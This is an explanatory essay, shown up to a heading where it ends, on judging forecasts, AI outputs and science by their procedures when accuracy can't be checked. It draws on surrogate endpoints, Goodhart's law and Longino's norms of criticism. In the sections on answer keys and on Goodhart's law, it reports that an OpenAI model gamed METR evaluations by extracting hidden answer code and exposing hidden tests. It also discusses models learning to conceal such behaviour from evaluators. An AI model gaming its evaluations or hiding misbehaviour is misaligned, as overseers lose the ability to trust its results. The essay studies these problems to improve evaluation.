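# Judging Knowledge-Producing Systems by Their Procedures When Accuracy Cannot Be Measured

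## What is a procedural criterion, and when is it evidence of accuracy?

A procedural criterion is a standard for how people or systems produce and examine claims, and an outsider can check whether it is met without knowing whether the claims are true. Such criteria bear on a standing problem in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how people come to know things from and with one another. The problem is how to judge claims that nobody can check in time. A coastal city must act on a panel's estimate of sea-level rise decades before anyone can measure the result. A company may want to use code that an AI system has written faster than its engineers can read it. People in this position usually look at how the claim came about, including who had the chance to object and what the author did with the objections.

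Meeting a procedural criterion may or may not correlate with accuracy, and this has to be checked empirically for each criterion. The tools for checking it come mostly from elementary probability and from medicine, where researchers have long had to judge treatments by early signs.

### Two forecasters without a track record

A farmers' cooperative wants to know whether the price of wheat will be above a certain level at harvest. Two forecasters, Ruth and Martin, offer their services, and neither has done this work before. The cooperative wants to know each one's reliability, meaning the share of their forecasts that are correct over the range of questions it will ask. The definition includes the range because a forecaster who is right nine times in ten about wheat may do no better than chance about coffee.

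The cooperative cannot measure reliability because it has no ground truth, meaning correct answers against which to score the forecasts. Here, the ground truth would be the harvest prices for a few hundred past forecasts. The cooperative can see that Ruth writes out her reasons, sends the draft to two colleagues and revises it when they find a mistake, while Martin gives only a yes or a no. Circulating a reasoned draft is a procedural criterion, and Ruth meets it. If the cooperative hires her for that reason, it is using the criterion as a proxy, an observable substitute for reliability.

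Some proxies for accuracy are not procedural, such as a confident manner, a degree in economics, or agreement among several forecasters, though agreement is weaker evidence if they all read the same sources. People may also favour a procedure for reasons other than its value as a proxy. Some people defend open criticism because it is fair to the participants, and the philosopher Helen Longino, who proposed four norms for scientific communities, ties criticism to objectivity itself. The cooperative only wants to know whether Ruth's habits make her more likely to be right.

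### Why the truth may be missing

The harvest price does not exist yet, but the cooperative will have it if it waits. In other cases the answer exists but is too expensive to obtain. Clinical researchers often face both problems. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, lists the reasons investigators replace the outcome they care about with another one. The outcome may be rare or far off, so the trial would have to be very large or very long. Measuring it may also be invasive or expensive.

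Experts also dispute what would count as a correct answer to some questions. If the cooperative asks whether the coming drought will be "severe", a hydrologist may judge by the rivers and an economist by farm incomes, and they may still disagree once all the season's data are in.

What the cooperative can do depends on which of these obstacles it faces. If the truth will only be known later, it can hire Ruth now, keep her forecasts, and find out next year whether its criterion was any good. If checking is expensive, it can pay for a random sample of checks. But if people dispute the meaning of "severe", neither waiting nor paying for checks will help. Somebody has to set a standard before anyone can test whether a criterion correlates with accuracy.

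### What a clean sample of checks can support

Most organisations can check some things against ground truth, so the useful question is how much they can conclude from a given number of checks. The simplest case is when every check comes out well, and a rule of thumb covers it. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) explained it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

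Let r be the unknown error rate. A randomly chosen output is correct with probability 1 − r, so n independent random checks all come out clean with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The higher the error rate, the less likely a clean run. Now look for the largest r that would still leave a clean run a 5% chance:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) ≈ −r, so r ≈ 3/n. This is the "rule of three": with 95% confidence, the error rate is below about 3/n.

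So 300 random checks without a fault support the claim that a system's error rate is below 1%, since a system with an error rate of exactly 1% would pass them all only about 4.9% of the time. Supporting "below 0.1%" takes 3,000 clean checks. Each further tenfold reduction in the claimed rate requires ten times as many, so measurement becomes impractical at the low error rates where people most want assurance. With small samples, even a clean record can be compatible with a high rate of failure. None of the keyhole-surgery reports in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recorded a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, yet the upper limits on the rate of such injuries ranged across the reports from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

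The rule depends on assumptions that often fail in practice. The checked cases must be a random sample of the cases in which people will use the system, so 300 clean checks on easy questions don't support any claim about hard ones. The checker must also notice every error. If she catches only half of them, 300 clean checks support an error rate "below 2%", not below 1%, because the rule's 1% limit applies only to errors she would have caught.

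Prior knowledge matters too. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for stating prior information openly, partly because supposedly neutral priors give conflicting results. After 300 checks with no errors, a prior that treats all error rates as equally likely puts the 95% upper bound at about 1%, while Jeffreys's prior, another standard choice, puts it at about 0.64%. An observer should also be more confident in a pocket calculator after 300 correct answers than in a new machine with the same record whose predecessors failed one time in twenty. Knowledge of how a system produces its answers can be part of the prior, so an observer can use procedure and measurement together.

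### Answer keys come out of procedures too

Counting errors requires an answer key, and much can go wrong in making one. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) withdrew the company's support for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had built itself. The benchmark is a set of 500 programming problems from public software projects. For each problem, an AI model receives a description of a fault and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a fix. The model passes if its fix satisfies a set of automatic tests that it cannot see.

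In 2024, OpenAI had three engineers independently review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and it kept the 500 that seemed sound. For the audit, it took the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and had at least six experienced engineers examine each one. They still found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of these. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow. One problem's tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so many working solutions failed. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem was derived from a repair of three separate faults, but its description mentioned only one of them while its tests covered all three.

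OpenAI looked at problems that models kept failing, where flawed problems would show up, so the 59.4% can't be applied to the whole set. But the roughly 82 flawed problems it found mean that at least 16% of the 500 are flawed, even if the other 362 are sound. OpenAI had some interest in finding the test at fault, since it sells models that are scored on this test, but it published worked examples that any programmer can inspect.

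The key also erred in the opposite direction. The problems and their human-written repairs are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve as described, and on one of these its reasoning drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. A pass on such a problem is mainly evidence that the model had seen the answer. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later found breaking flaws in roughly 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks.

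Even with a sound key, evaluators must still decide what counts as a success. METR (2026), a nonprofit research group that tests AI models, faced this problem in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this horizon is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, not how long the model runs. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated in the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

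METR usually marks such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the long tasks then had no data left. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The scoring rule alone moved the estimate more than twentyfold. METR regarded none of the figures as robust. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was probably not far beyond its competitors.

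Measurement is better evidence of accuracy than other procedures are. The engineers who audited SWE-bench Verified could show that particular tests were wrong, because a correct repair works whether or not it passes the tests. But in practice "accuracy" means agreement with an answer key, which has its own error rate.

### What passing a criterion is worth

Bayes' rule gives the worth of a proxy exactly. Call a forecaster reliable if she is right at least nine times in ten, and suppose the cooperative starts with even odds on Ruth. Suppose also that 80% of reliable forecasters circulate a reasoned draft, and 40% of unreliable ones do. Out of 100 of each, 80 reliable and 40 unreliable forecasters pass. That makes 120 who pass, of whom 80 are reliable, so the probability that Ruth is reliable rises from 50% to 67%. In terms of odds:

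odds after = odds before × (share of reliable forecasters who pass ÷ share of unreliable forecasters who pass)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, which is 2 here. The criterion affects the probability only through this ratio, so the share of reliable forecasters who meet it matters little by itself. If 95% of reliable and 90% of unreliable forecasters meet a criterion, meeting it raises the probability only to 51%. If 20% of reliable and 2% of unreliable forecasters meet it, the probability rises to 91%. Failing a criterion is also evidence. Because 20% of reliable and 60% of unreliable forecasters fail to circulate a draft, a failure lowers Martin's probability to 25%.

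The probability that Ruth is reliable depends a good deal on the starting odds. If only one forecaster in ten is reliable, her draft raises that probability from 10% to 18%, and the cooperative would probably be hiring an unreliable forecaster.

Suppose Ruth also publishes a correction whenever she finds an old mistake, as do 80% of reliable forecasters and 40% of unreliable ones. If reliable forecasters are equally likely to publish corrections whether or not they circulate drafts, and the same is true of unreliable forecasters, the two habits are independent within each group and their ratios multiply. The odds that Ruth is reliable become four to one, a probability of 80%. If the second check were instead whether Ruth's colleagues received her draft, it would be redundant. Everyone who circulates a draft passes that check, reliable or not, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at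 67%.

Most real pairs of criteria lie somewhere between these cases, and the difference between the cases grows quickly as a checklist gets longer. Ten independent criteria of this strength would give odds of about a thousand to one. If all ten only reflect that a forecaster works in a well-staffed office, the odds stay at two to one, and adding more criteria of this kind would not raise them.

Forecasters may also learn that the cooperative hires people who circulate drafts. Suppose unreliable forecasters start doing so, until 76% of them pass. Of the 156 forecasters who pass, 80 are reliable, so a forecaster who passes now has a 51% probability of being reliable. From outside, this would look like progress, because the share of all forecasters who meet the standard has risen from 60% to 78%. But nobody's forecasts have changed, and the criterion now barely helps the cooperative tell reliable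 forecasters from unreliable ones.

These calculations need the 80% and the 40%, which the cooperative cannot get from Ruth and Martin. It has to find forecasters whose forecasts can already be checked, then count how many of the good ones and how many of the bad ones circulated drafts. So a proxy for reliability has to meet three conditions: someone has validated it on cases with known answers, the relation found there also holds in cases without them, and that relation survives once people start aiming at the proxy. Validation mostly takes patience and data, although easily checked questions tend to be short-term and well defined, and the ones that worry people are neither. Some proxies that looked excellent have failed the other two conditions.

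### Why a correlate is not yet a substitute

In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome of interest, such as blood pressure in place of heart attacks or tumour size in place of survival. Prentice argued in 1989 that a surrogate must do more than correlate strongly with the outcome. Because trials compare treatments, he required that a test of the hypothesis that a treatment makes no difference to the surrogate also be a valid test of the hypothesis that it makes no difference to the outcome.

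He turned the definition into a condition that researchers can work with. Write S(t) for a patient's surrogate history up to time t, x for the treatment, and λ for the rate at which the true outcome, death for instance, occurs. Then

λ(t; S(t), x) = λ(t; S(t))

Once the surrogate history is known, knowing the treatment must not improve the prediction of death. The surrogate must therefore capture the treatment's whole effect on death, and it must also be related to death. Prentice's example of using a diagnosis of advanced breast cancer as a surrogate for death in screening trials shows how strict this condition is. The definition of "advanced" must be broad enough that the cancers it excludes cause almost no deaths. It must also be narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk of death whether or not they were screened, and each requirement makes the other harder to meet.

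A surrogate is therefore valid only for particular treatments. Prentice wrote that blood-pressure readings may be a useful surrogate when comparing drugs that lower blood pressure, but are unlikely to be one for drugs that lower cholesterol. He was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates in general, and cited a large prevention trial in which lower blood pressure, less smoking and lower cholesterol did not bring the expected reduction in heart disease.

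The best-known failure involves irregular heartbeats. After a heart attack, patients with certain irregular beats have almost four times the risk of dying from cardiac causes. Three new drugs suppressed these beats very well, and American regulators approved them on that basis for patients with severe forms of the condition. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that more than 200,000 people a year came to take the drugs in the United States before anyone had tested whether they saved lives. A trial then compared the drugs with a placebo. In the final count for two of the drugs, 63 of 755 patients taking them died (8.3%), against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%) (Journal Watch, 1991). The correlation between irregular beats and death was real, but suppressing the beats with these drugs more than doubled the death rate.

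Fleming and DeMets concluded that "a correlate does not a surrogate make", and gave several reasons why a treatment's effect on a surrogate may not predict its effect on the outcome. The surrogate may not be on the causal path to the outcome. There may be several causal paths, with the treatment acting only on the one that runs through the surrogate, or only on the others. Most important in their view, the treatment may have effects unrelated to the disease. Their figures for cholesterol fit this last pattern. Across 50 trials, treatments lowered cholesterol by an average of 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and overall mortality rose by 1%. A later drug, simvastatin, lowered cholesterol by 25% and total mortality by 30%, so whether lower cholesterol predicts lower mortality can depend on the treatment.

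According to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a 2022 paper on cancer trials, candidate surrogates usually predict how an individual patient will fare, but more rarely predict what a treatment will do. Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) pointed out that Prentice's condition is hard to verify and matches his own definition only for yes-or-no outcomes. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, published in April 2026, simulated cancer screening trials, a setting close to Prentice's own example. The simulated trials had a 76% chance of detecting an effect on advanced cancers and a 37% chance of detecting one on deaths. The study therefore argues that a single trial that finds an effect on advanced cancers but not on deaths does not prove the surrogate invalid.

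In the procedural case, reliability corresponds to survival, the procedural criterion to the heartbeat, and the treatment to anything that changes how forecasters work, such as a client's demand that they circulate their drafts. Prentice's condition then requires that two forecasters whose drafts receive the same amount of criticism be equally accurate, whether they sought the criticism or a contract required it. There is little reason to expect this. Suppose forecasters who seek criticism voluntarily are right 60% of the time, plus two percentage points for every hour of it, and those who receive it under contract are right 50% of the time, plus one point per hour. Hours of criticism predict accuracy perfectly within each group, but a client who ranks all forecasters by hours will prefer a contract forecaster with eight hours, who is right 58% of the time, to a voluntary one with three hours,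 who is right 66% of the time.

### When the proxy becomes a target

The best-known statement of the remaining difficulty is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his 1975 remark, made about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the later wording, that when a measure becomes a target it ceases to be a good measure, to Keith Hoskin in 1996 and to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it a year later. Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997) was about audits of British universities, a case close to the present one. She observed that the auditors examined the institution's provision for education more than the education of the students.

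The law covers several mechanisms, which call for different responses. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the usual division into four, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The mildest mechanism is regressional. A proxy is the quality one wants plus some error, so picking the highest scorer also selects for lucky error. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, a forecaster who scores four points above average on the proxy is, on average, only two points above average in quality. She is still the right choice, and the cooperative need only discount her score.

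In the extremal form, the relation between the criterion and accuracy breaks down outside the usual range. Careful forecasters document their work, but a forecaster who documents everything has no time left to study wheat. The contract forecasters illustrate the causal form. If conscientiousness leads people both to circulate drafts and to forecast well, making careless people circulate drafts may not improve their forecasts. In the adversarial form, someone has a motive to game the criterion. Martin, for example, could pass by asking two friends to raise weak objections to his draft and answering them at length.

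The harm from selecting on a measure depends partly on how the measure's error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies a very simple model, M = G + ξ, in which the measure M is the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ. If the discrepancy is normally distributed, Goodhart's law is weak, and selecting on the measure still helps. If extreme discrepancies are common enough, and more common than extreme values of the goal, the law is strong, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with lower quality. A cooperative looking for the best forecaster among ten thousand applicants should worry about this more than one choosing between two. An ordinary validation study may not reveal the problem, because most of its cases lie in the middle of the range.

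The adversarial form was for some time a future concern for machines. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which models learned to score well on an imperfect automatic judge. It leaves out adversarial behaviour because the models were "not powerful enough to implement adversarial strategies", and it says its results might not hold for models that are. Four years later, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests used to mark its work.

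METR found the model's visible misbehaviour in that episode somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported it and does not train the model on its written reasoning. Such training might teach the model to hide its intentions there. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's text before publication; METR states that it changed no conclusions as a result.) METR wrote that it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to evade detection. The arithmetic used for Ruth's drafts shows how a clean record could be a bad sign. Suppose 80% of reliable systems have a clean record, and 90% of unreliable ones do because they have become good at concealment. A clean record then lowers the probability that a system is reliable from 50% to 47%. METR added that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to find out whether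 models had learned to evade detection, and the usual tests before a model's release do not give them that access.

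## Which procedural criteria does social epistemology propose?

Ruth sends her draft to two colleagues because they may notice a mistake that she has missed. But if the same teacher taught all three of them that a dry spring means expensive wheat, the colleagues will probably not question that step of her argument. Helen Longino designed her procedural criteria to address this problem. Her account, critical contextual empiricism, treats experience as the basis of scientific knowledge but holds that data count as evidence only in the context of other assumptions. Claims become objective when people criticise those assumptions in a community that meets four norms.

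### From bones and stones to a hypothesis

Longino's argument starts from the observation that scientists describe their data in one set of terms and their hypotheses in another. For example, a list of bones and chipped stones, with their depths and dates, does not contain the word "hunter". No rule of logic leads from the list to a hypothesis about hunting, and the list cannot rule out every alternative. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

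Background assumptions fill the gap between evidence and hypothesis. A doctor who takes red spots as evidence of measles assumes that measles causes such spots. Plenty of evidence supports that assumption, but only given further assumptions, such as that earlier doctors diagnosed their patients correctly. Longino writes in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002, revised January 2025) that anyone who follows this chain far enough will reach assumptions for which no evidence is available.

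In her first book, *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she applied the argument to two accounts of human evolution. On the "man the hunter" account, men's hunting drove the development of tools and cooperation. On the "woman the gatherer" account, women drove that development by inventing tools to dig up and prepare plants. Both sides had the same fossils and chipped stones. People who assume men made the tools see weapons and butchers' knives, while people who assume women made them see implements for cutting and pounding roots.

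The assumptions came from sources other than the stones. The Conversation's *Forget Man the Hunter* describes a common argument that because men and women divide labour and power unequally today, they must have done so in prehistory. According to Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather*, scholars also relied on a belief that women were incapable of great physical exertion. In 1967, when most people held that belief, a race manager tried to push the runner Kathrine Switzer off the Boston Marathon course. Both articles argue that the hunting account is wrong, though some anthropologists dispute their version of the field's history. Longino's point doesn't depend on which side is right, but it is affected by how far each assumption can be tested. Once critics had pointed out the belief about exertion, anyone could test it by watching women run marathons,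 but the assumption about prehistoric labour can't be tested that way because nobody can watch prehistoric people divide their work.

A scientist who holds such an assumption will have trouble noticing it, because her data fit it. Longino concludes that only criticism within or between communities can check the arbitrary dominance of personal preference, because there is no higher standpoint from which anyone could settle the matter.

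Criticism can do this only if some critics reject the assumption. Longino's entry cites a 2005 study by the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who found that almost every evolutionary account of the female orgasm assumed the trait must be an adaptation. Researchers who argued vigorously over which adaptation it was would never have questioned that premise. Surviving criticism doesn't prove an assumption true. Philosophers disagree about whether surviving criticism is part of what makes a claim knowledge or only a sign that the claim is true.

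### Older ideas of criticism

Karl Popper put criticism at the centre of science before Longino (2001) did, but in *The Fate of Knowledge* she finds two ideas of it in his work. The first is logical. A theory that implies something false is itself false, and one competent person can work this out alone. The second is social, with scientists trying to expose the faults in one another's theories. She objects that Popper treats the logical relations as settled, although many sets of assumptions can connect a theory to the same data. For example, a heap of stone tools with no animal bones nearby counts against the hunting account only if bones would have survived in that soil. She is closer to John Stuart Mill, who thought that open discussion removes errors, improves people's beliefs and keeps the reasons for them fresh in their minds.

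The sociologist Robert Merton listed norms for science in 1942. Scientists should judge claims without regard to who makes them, share their results, act disinterestedly and subject every claim to organised scepticism. Longino's equality norm resembles the first of these, and her norm requiring venues for criticism supports the last. She does not require disinterestedness, so scientists may be partisans as long as partisans of other views can answer them. Merton's list also has no real counterpart to her demand that a community's beliefs change in response to criticism.

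### The four norms and how to observe them

The first norm calls for recognised venues for criticising evidence, methods, assumptions and reasoning, usually journals, conferences and peer review. Longino wanted criticism to earn scientists nearly as much credit as original research, since few people will spend a year checking somebody else's result without credit. Venues should catch errors that survive only because no outsider has examined the work, or because outsiders who found them had nowhere to report them. An observer could count the critical replies a journal receives and prints, note how long they take to appear, and ask whether the critics could get the raw data. Carole Lee and colleagues, whose 2013 review of research on peer review is cited in Longino's entry, argued that editors should do much more to make authors supply data to reviewers.

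An observer who only counts venues for criticism may include some that host very little of it. The philosopher Miriam Solomon examined the consensus conferences that the US National Institutes of Health convened on medical questions. She found that they tended to take place after researchers had already reached a consensus, and served mainly to pass it on to doctors, insurers and the public.

Uptake of criticism, the second norm, requires a community's beliefs to change over time in response to criticism made within it, so tolerating dissent is not enough. A community may keep a belief if it has a good answer to the criticism. The norm should catch errors that are widely known but uncorrected. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports work by John Ioannidis and collaborators showing that scientists seldom try to replicate results, and that contradicted results persist in the literature.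 An observer could therefore check whether researchers stop relying on a refuted claim, and how long they take. Counting retractions would not always show when researchers changed their minds. The journal that published Andrew Wakefield's 1998 claim of a link between the MMR vaccine and autism did not retract it until 2010, long after most specialists had rejected it.

The observer also has to ask what the community changes in response to. If critics raise 100 objections, 50 of them sound, a community might revise its claims after 40 of the sound objections and 40 of the unsound ones. Its revision rate is 80% for both kinds, so its revisions do not track the quality of the criticism. A second community that revises after 35 sound objections and 5 unsound ones changes its claims half as often but satisfies the norm of uptake far better. To tell the two apart, the observer must know which objections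 were sound, which takes some expertise in the subject, though often less than establishing whether the final claims are true. Uptake is therefore only partly a procedural criterion, because an outsider can see that a revision took place but may not be able to tell whether it was the right response. The easiest way to imitate uptake is to thank the critic and add a paragraph on limitations to the paper without changing its conclusion.

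Under the third norm, the community must have public standards for judging theories and observations. If Ruth's colleagues object that her forecast rests on only three harvests, the objection has force because forecasters generally accept that three is too few. Without such standards, editors can decide by private taste, and each side of a dispute can judge by its own rule. An observer can check whether the community published its standards before the results came in, and whether two reviewers applying them to the same paper reach similar verdicts. Researchers who study peer review often find that reviewers' verdicts differ. Lee has suggested that reviewers may share values but interpret and weigh them differently, so low agreement doesn't by itself show that a field lacks standards. High agreement may not show much either, if every author ticks the journal's checklist and the editors still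 choose papers for their surprising results.

*What counts as relevant criticism* (Lari, 2024) uses an example from economics to show that this norm creates a problem within Longino's account. Feminist economists complain that the goals of mainstream economics are too narrow. Longino holds that a community's goals should be open to criticism, but she also judges a criticism's relevance by whether it bears on the community's goals and standards. Mainstream economists could therefore cite her account to dismiss the complaint as irrelevant. Lari proposes separating ordinary research, where critics must argue from the field's goals, from discussion about the field, where they can appeal to broader goals of science. An auditor would then have to check that discussion about the field takes place.

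Longino calls the last norm perhaps the most controversial. Her 1990 book asked for equality of intellectual authority, which she later tempered. Every perspective starts with the capacity to contribute to criticism, but people can lose equal standing by failing to engage with criticism or respond to it. This norm should catch assumptions that survive because the people who would challenge them lack the standing to do so. The 2013 review by Lee and colleagues found documented bias in peer review by gender, language, nationality and prestige. An observer could test for unequal standing by sending reviewers the same paper under different names, or by checking whether similar objections get replies regardless of who raises them. Counting the women on a panel is easier, but it doesn't show whether anyone answers their objections. If nobody does, their presence may even do harm, because the panel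 can cite it as proof that it has heard them.

Longino meant these four norms to supplement accuracy and consistency, which scientists already accept as standards. The norms themselves do not require contact with measurable facts. *Theology as social knowledge* (Page, 2025) applies them to theology, where there are no known answers to check doctrines against. A community of theologians could fully meet all four, which shows that the norms presuppose little, as a procedural criterion should. For the same reason, a field could score high on all four and still have no means of finding out that it is wrong.

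### Who gets a hearing

The most practical difficulty with tempered equality is deciding who belongs to the community. Science for the People's *The Deep Sociality of Science* states the norm as equal authority among the "qualified". If the community decides who is qualified, it can exclude its critics through the qualifications it sets.

Sample (2023), in *Critical Contextual Empiricism and the Politics of Knowledge*, argues that every theory of how to produce knowledge excludes some people from authority, including many who are neither dishonest nor incapable of reasoning. He mentions AIDS activists, who fought the medical establishment for credibility in the 1980s, and people who promoted hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 and resented the preference for randomised trials. Both groups challenged the experts' methods from outside. Under Longino's norm, both would get a hearing at first, and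 their standing would then depend on how they responded to the replies. Many AIDS activists engaged with researchers by learning how trials work and arguing about their design. A promoter of hydroxychloroquine who kept citing the same anecdotes after researchers had explained what was wrong with them would lose standing. This seems to me the right way for such a norm to work, since standing depends on conduct rather than credentials.

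Someone must still decide whether a reply is adequate, and in large collaborations few people can. The philosopher John Hardwig pointed out in 1985 that no single member of a big physics experiment fully understands the evidence for its result. A critic may be qualified to judge only one part of the work and have to trust the rest.

In 2011, Hicks raised the harder case of Nazi science. If objectivity needs people with different assumptions, a community without Nazis seems to be missing a perspective. The norms provide part of an answer. A Nazi who refuses to consider an objection because a Jewish physicist raised it is failing to engage with criticism, so he forfeits his standing. Hearing a view that somebody puts forward is also different from recruiting advocates for it. But a courteous racist would keep his standing as long as he answered every critic. A community could exclude him on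 political grounds, and Sample argues that Longino's account does rest on a form of political liberalism, even though Longino defends it mainly on epistemic grounds.

In *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, Freedman (2009) doubts that diversity has the epistemic value Longino claims for it. Freedman reads Longino's objectivity as agreement among peers about their own standards. A community that valued simplicity could reach such agreement as well as one that valued diversity, and the two might contradict each other. Freedman still wants diverse communities, because their research reflects a wider range of human needs, but she calls this a political reason. Her objection counts against any claim that diversity will bring accuracy, but not against the more modest claim that people who reject an assumption are more likely to notice it than people who share it.

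### Research that complies and misleads

Manuela Fernández Pinto and Saana Jukola have argued that Longino's norms work poorly for commercial research. A drug company can publish in good journals, answer its reviewers, follow accepted statistical standards and treat every critic politely, while still choosing which questions to study and which results to submit. If it runs 20 trials of a useless drug, each with a 5% chance of a falsely favourable result, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the company gets one and publishes only that trial, reviewers may find nothing wrong with the paper because they never see the other 19 trials.

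A defender of the norms can reply that they apply to whole communities, and that a community whose critics cannot see most of the trials lacks effective venues for criticism. This is a fair reading of Longino, but it makes the norm much harder to check, because the observer must look for unpublished research and the company controls access to it.

Companies can also pay for criticism. Opponents of limits on fossil fuels have exploited the complexity of climate research to spread public doubt about it, and answering them takes up scientists' time. Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed in 2015 that dissent harms the growth of knowledge when four conditions all hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, it protects producers at the public's expense, and the risks to producers and to the public fall largely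 on different people.

The second condition is the most useful to an observer, who can compare a study's methods with the field's published standards. It is also the easiest to abuse, since a critic of those standards may well break them. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann have argued that criteria of this sort do not reliably separate harmful dissent from useful dissent. *Beyond Science Wars Redux* (2019) also rejects the idea that scholars should unite with scientists against the "merchants of doubt", and looks to feminist philosophy of science for a form of criticism that deserves trust.

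Kirstin Borgerson amended the norms, drawing on the experience of medical researchers. She gave diversity of perspectives a central place and specified three of the four norms more closely. She used the amended account to answer the worry about manufactured uncertainty and Alvin Goldman's suggestion that science needs a "healthy dogmatism", in which researchers hold on to a theory despite criticism. Trial registration in medicine illustrates the value of closer specification. When researchers must register a trial before it starts, an outsider can compare the register with the journals and count the missing results. In the example above, the outsider would find 20 registered trials and one paper, and would know not to rely on the paper even without knowing whether the drug works.

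### Equality in an actual argument

A community can give everyone the right to object and still ignore most people. Dutilh Novaes (2023) argues that people choose whose arguments to consider by how reliable and trustworthy the source seems, so the source may matter more than the quality of the argument. Readers may therefore dismiss an unknown researcher's objection without considering it, even if the journal has followed all its rules.

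The style of argument matters too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Argumentation* describes how a preference for combative argument sidelines people who engage with one another's reasoning in other ways. Janice Moulton called the dominant style in philosophy the "Adversary Method" in 1983. *Adversarial Argument, Belief Change, and Vulnerability* (Howes and Hundleby, 2021) points out that losing an argument can also be harmful, because people who argue expose themselves to unwanted changes of belief. A junior researcher with an insecure post may have more to lose from such an exchange than the professor she criticises.

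Meynell (2026), in *An Invitation to Transformation*, an article in *Informal Logic*, applies Catherine Hundleby's work to tempered equality. This includes Hundleby's writing on standpoint theory, which holds that accepted theories tend to reflect the interests of the powerful and that the people they exclude can be expected to supply alternatives. Borgerson had denied that Longino's account needed a central insight from this theory. Meynell thinks the theory can strengthen the account, and recommends including marginalised people throughout the scientific process. The question and the categories have already been chosen by the time a paper reaches its reviewers. She also considers approaches to argument that might serve equality better than combat does, such as invitational rhetoric, in which speakers try to help others understand their view rather than defeat them.

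An observer could record some of this from the minutes of a meeting. She could count how often objections phrased as questions get answers, compared with those phrased as attacks, and check whether the speaker's rank affects the response. She should still expect rank and reputation to have some effect, because people who cannot check every argument have good reason to treat a speaker's record as evidence. Under Longino's norm, people lose standing if they fail to engage, but the norm does not address people who engage faithfully and are usually wrong. If the community has kept a record of who was right, ignoring it would waste useful evidence.

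## Are the criteria part of what makes a result knowledge, or only signs that it is true?

A community can satisfy all four of Longino's norms while ignoring evidence about which of its members are usually right. Whether that is a defect depends on why the norms matter. If they matter because they lead people to true beliefs, a community should drop any norm that does this badly. But if surviving criticism under the norms is part of what makes a claim knowledge, the norms don't need a record of accuracy to justify them, and it may be wrong to call them a "proxy".

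### A cake, a trial and a series of bets

Political philosophers have faced a similar choice about justice. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) distinguished three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. Suppose several people should get equal shares of a cake, and the one who cuts it takes the last piece. If he can cut evenly and wants as much as he can get, he will make the pieces equal. Rawls called this perfect procedural justice, because people know the right result before the cake is cut and the procedure is sure to produce it.

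A criminal trial also has a right result, which is to convict the defendant if and only if he committed the offence. But no rules of evidence can guarantee it, and a court may convict an innocent man even though nobody has broken a rule. This is imperfect procedural justice. In pure procedural justice, there is no right result apart from the procedure. If people freely make a series of fair bets and nobody cheats, the money is fairly distributed, whoever ends up with it. A fair lottery works the same way.

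Rawls added that a pure procedure makes a result fair only if it is actually carried out. Almost any distribution of money could have come from fair bets, so if that possibility were enough, a thief could justify keeping stolen money by saying he might have won it.

No method of inquiry guarantees the truth, so inquiry is not much like cutting the cake. Forecasting the price of wheat resembles the trial, because whether the price will be above the cooperative's level doesn't depend on what Ruth's colleagues thought of her draft. Deciding what counts as a "severe" drought is closer to the bets, because there may be no correct definition for the hydrologist and the economist to discover, though some definitions will serve the farmers better than others. The two models also have different implications for claims that nobody has examined yet. An innocent man is innocent before his trial begins,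 but if scientific knowledge resembles the winnings from a bet, a claim that would survive criticism isn't knowledge until critics have examined it.

### Judging a practice by the true belief it yields

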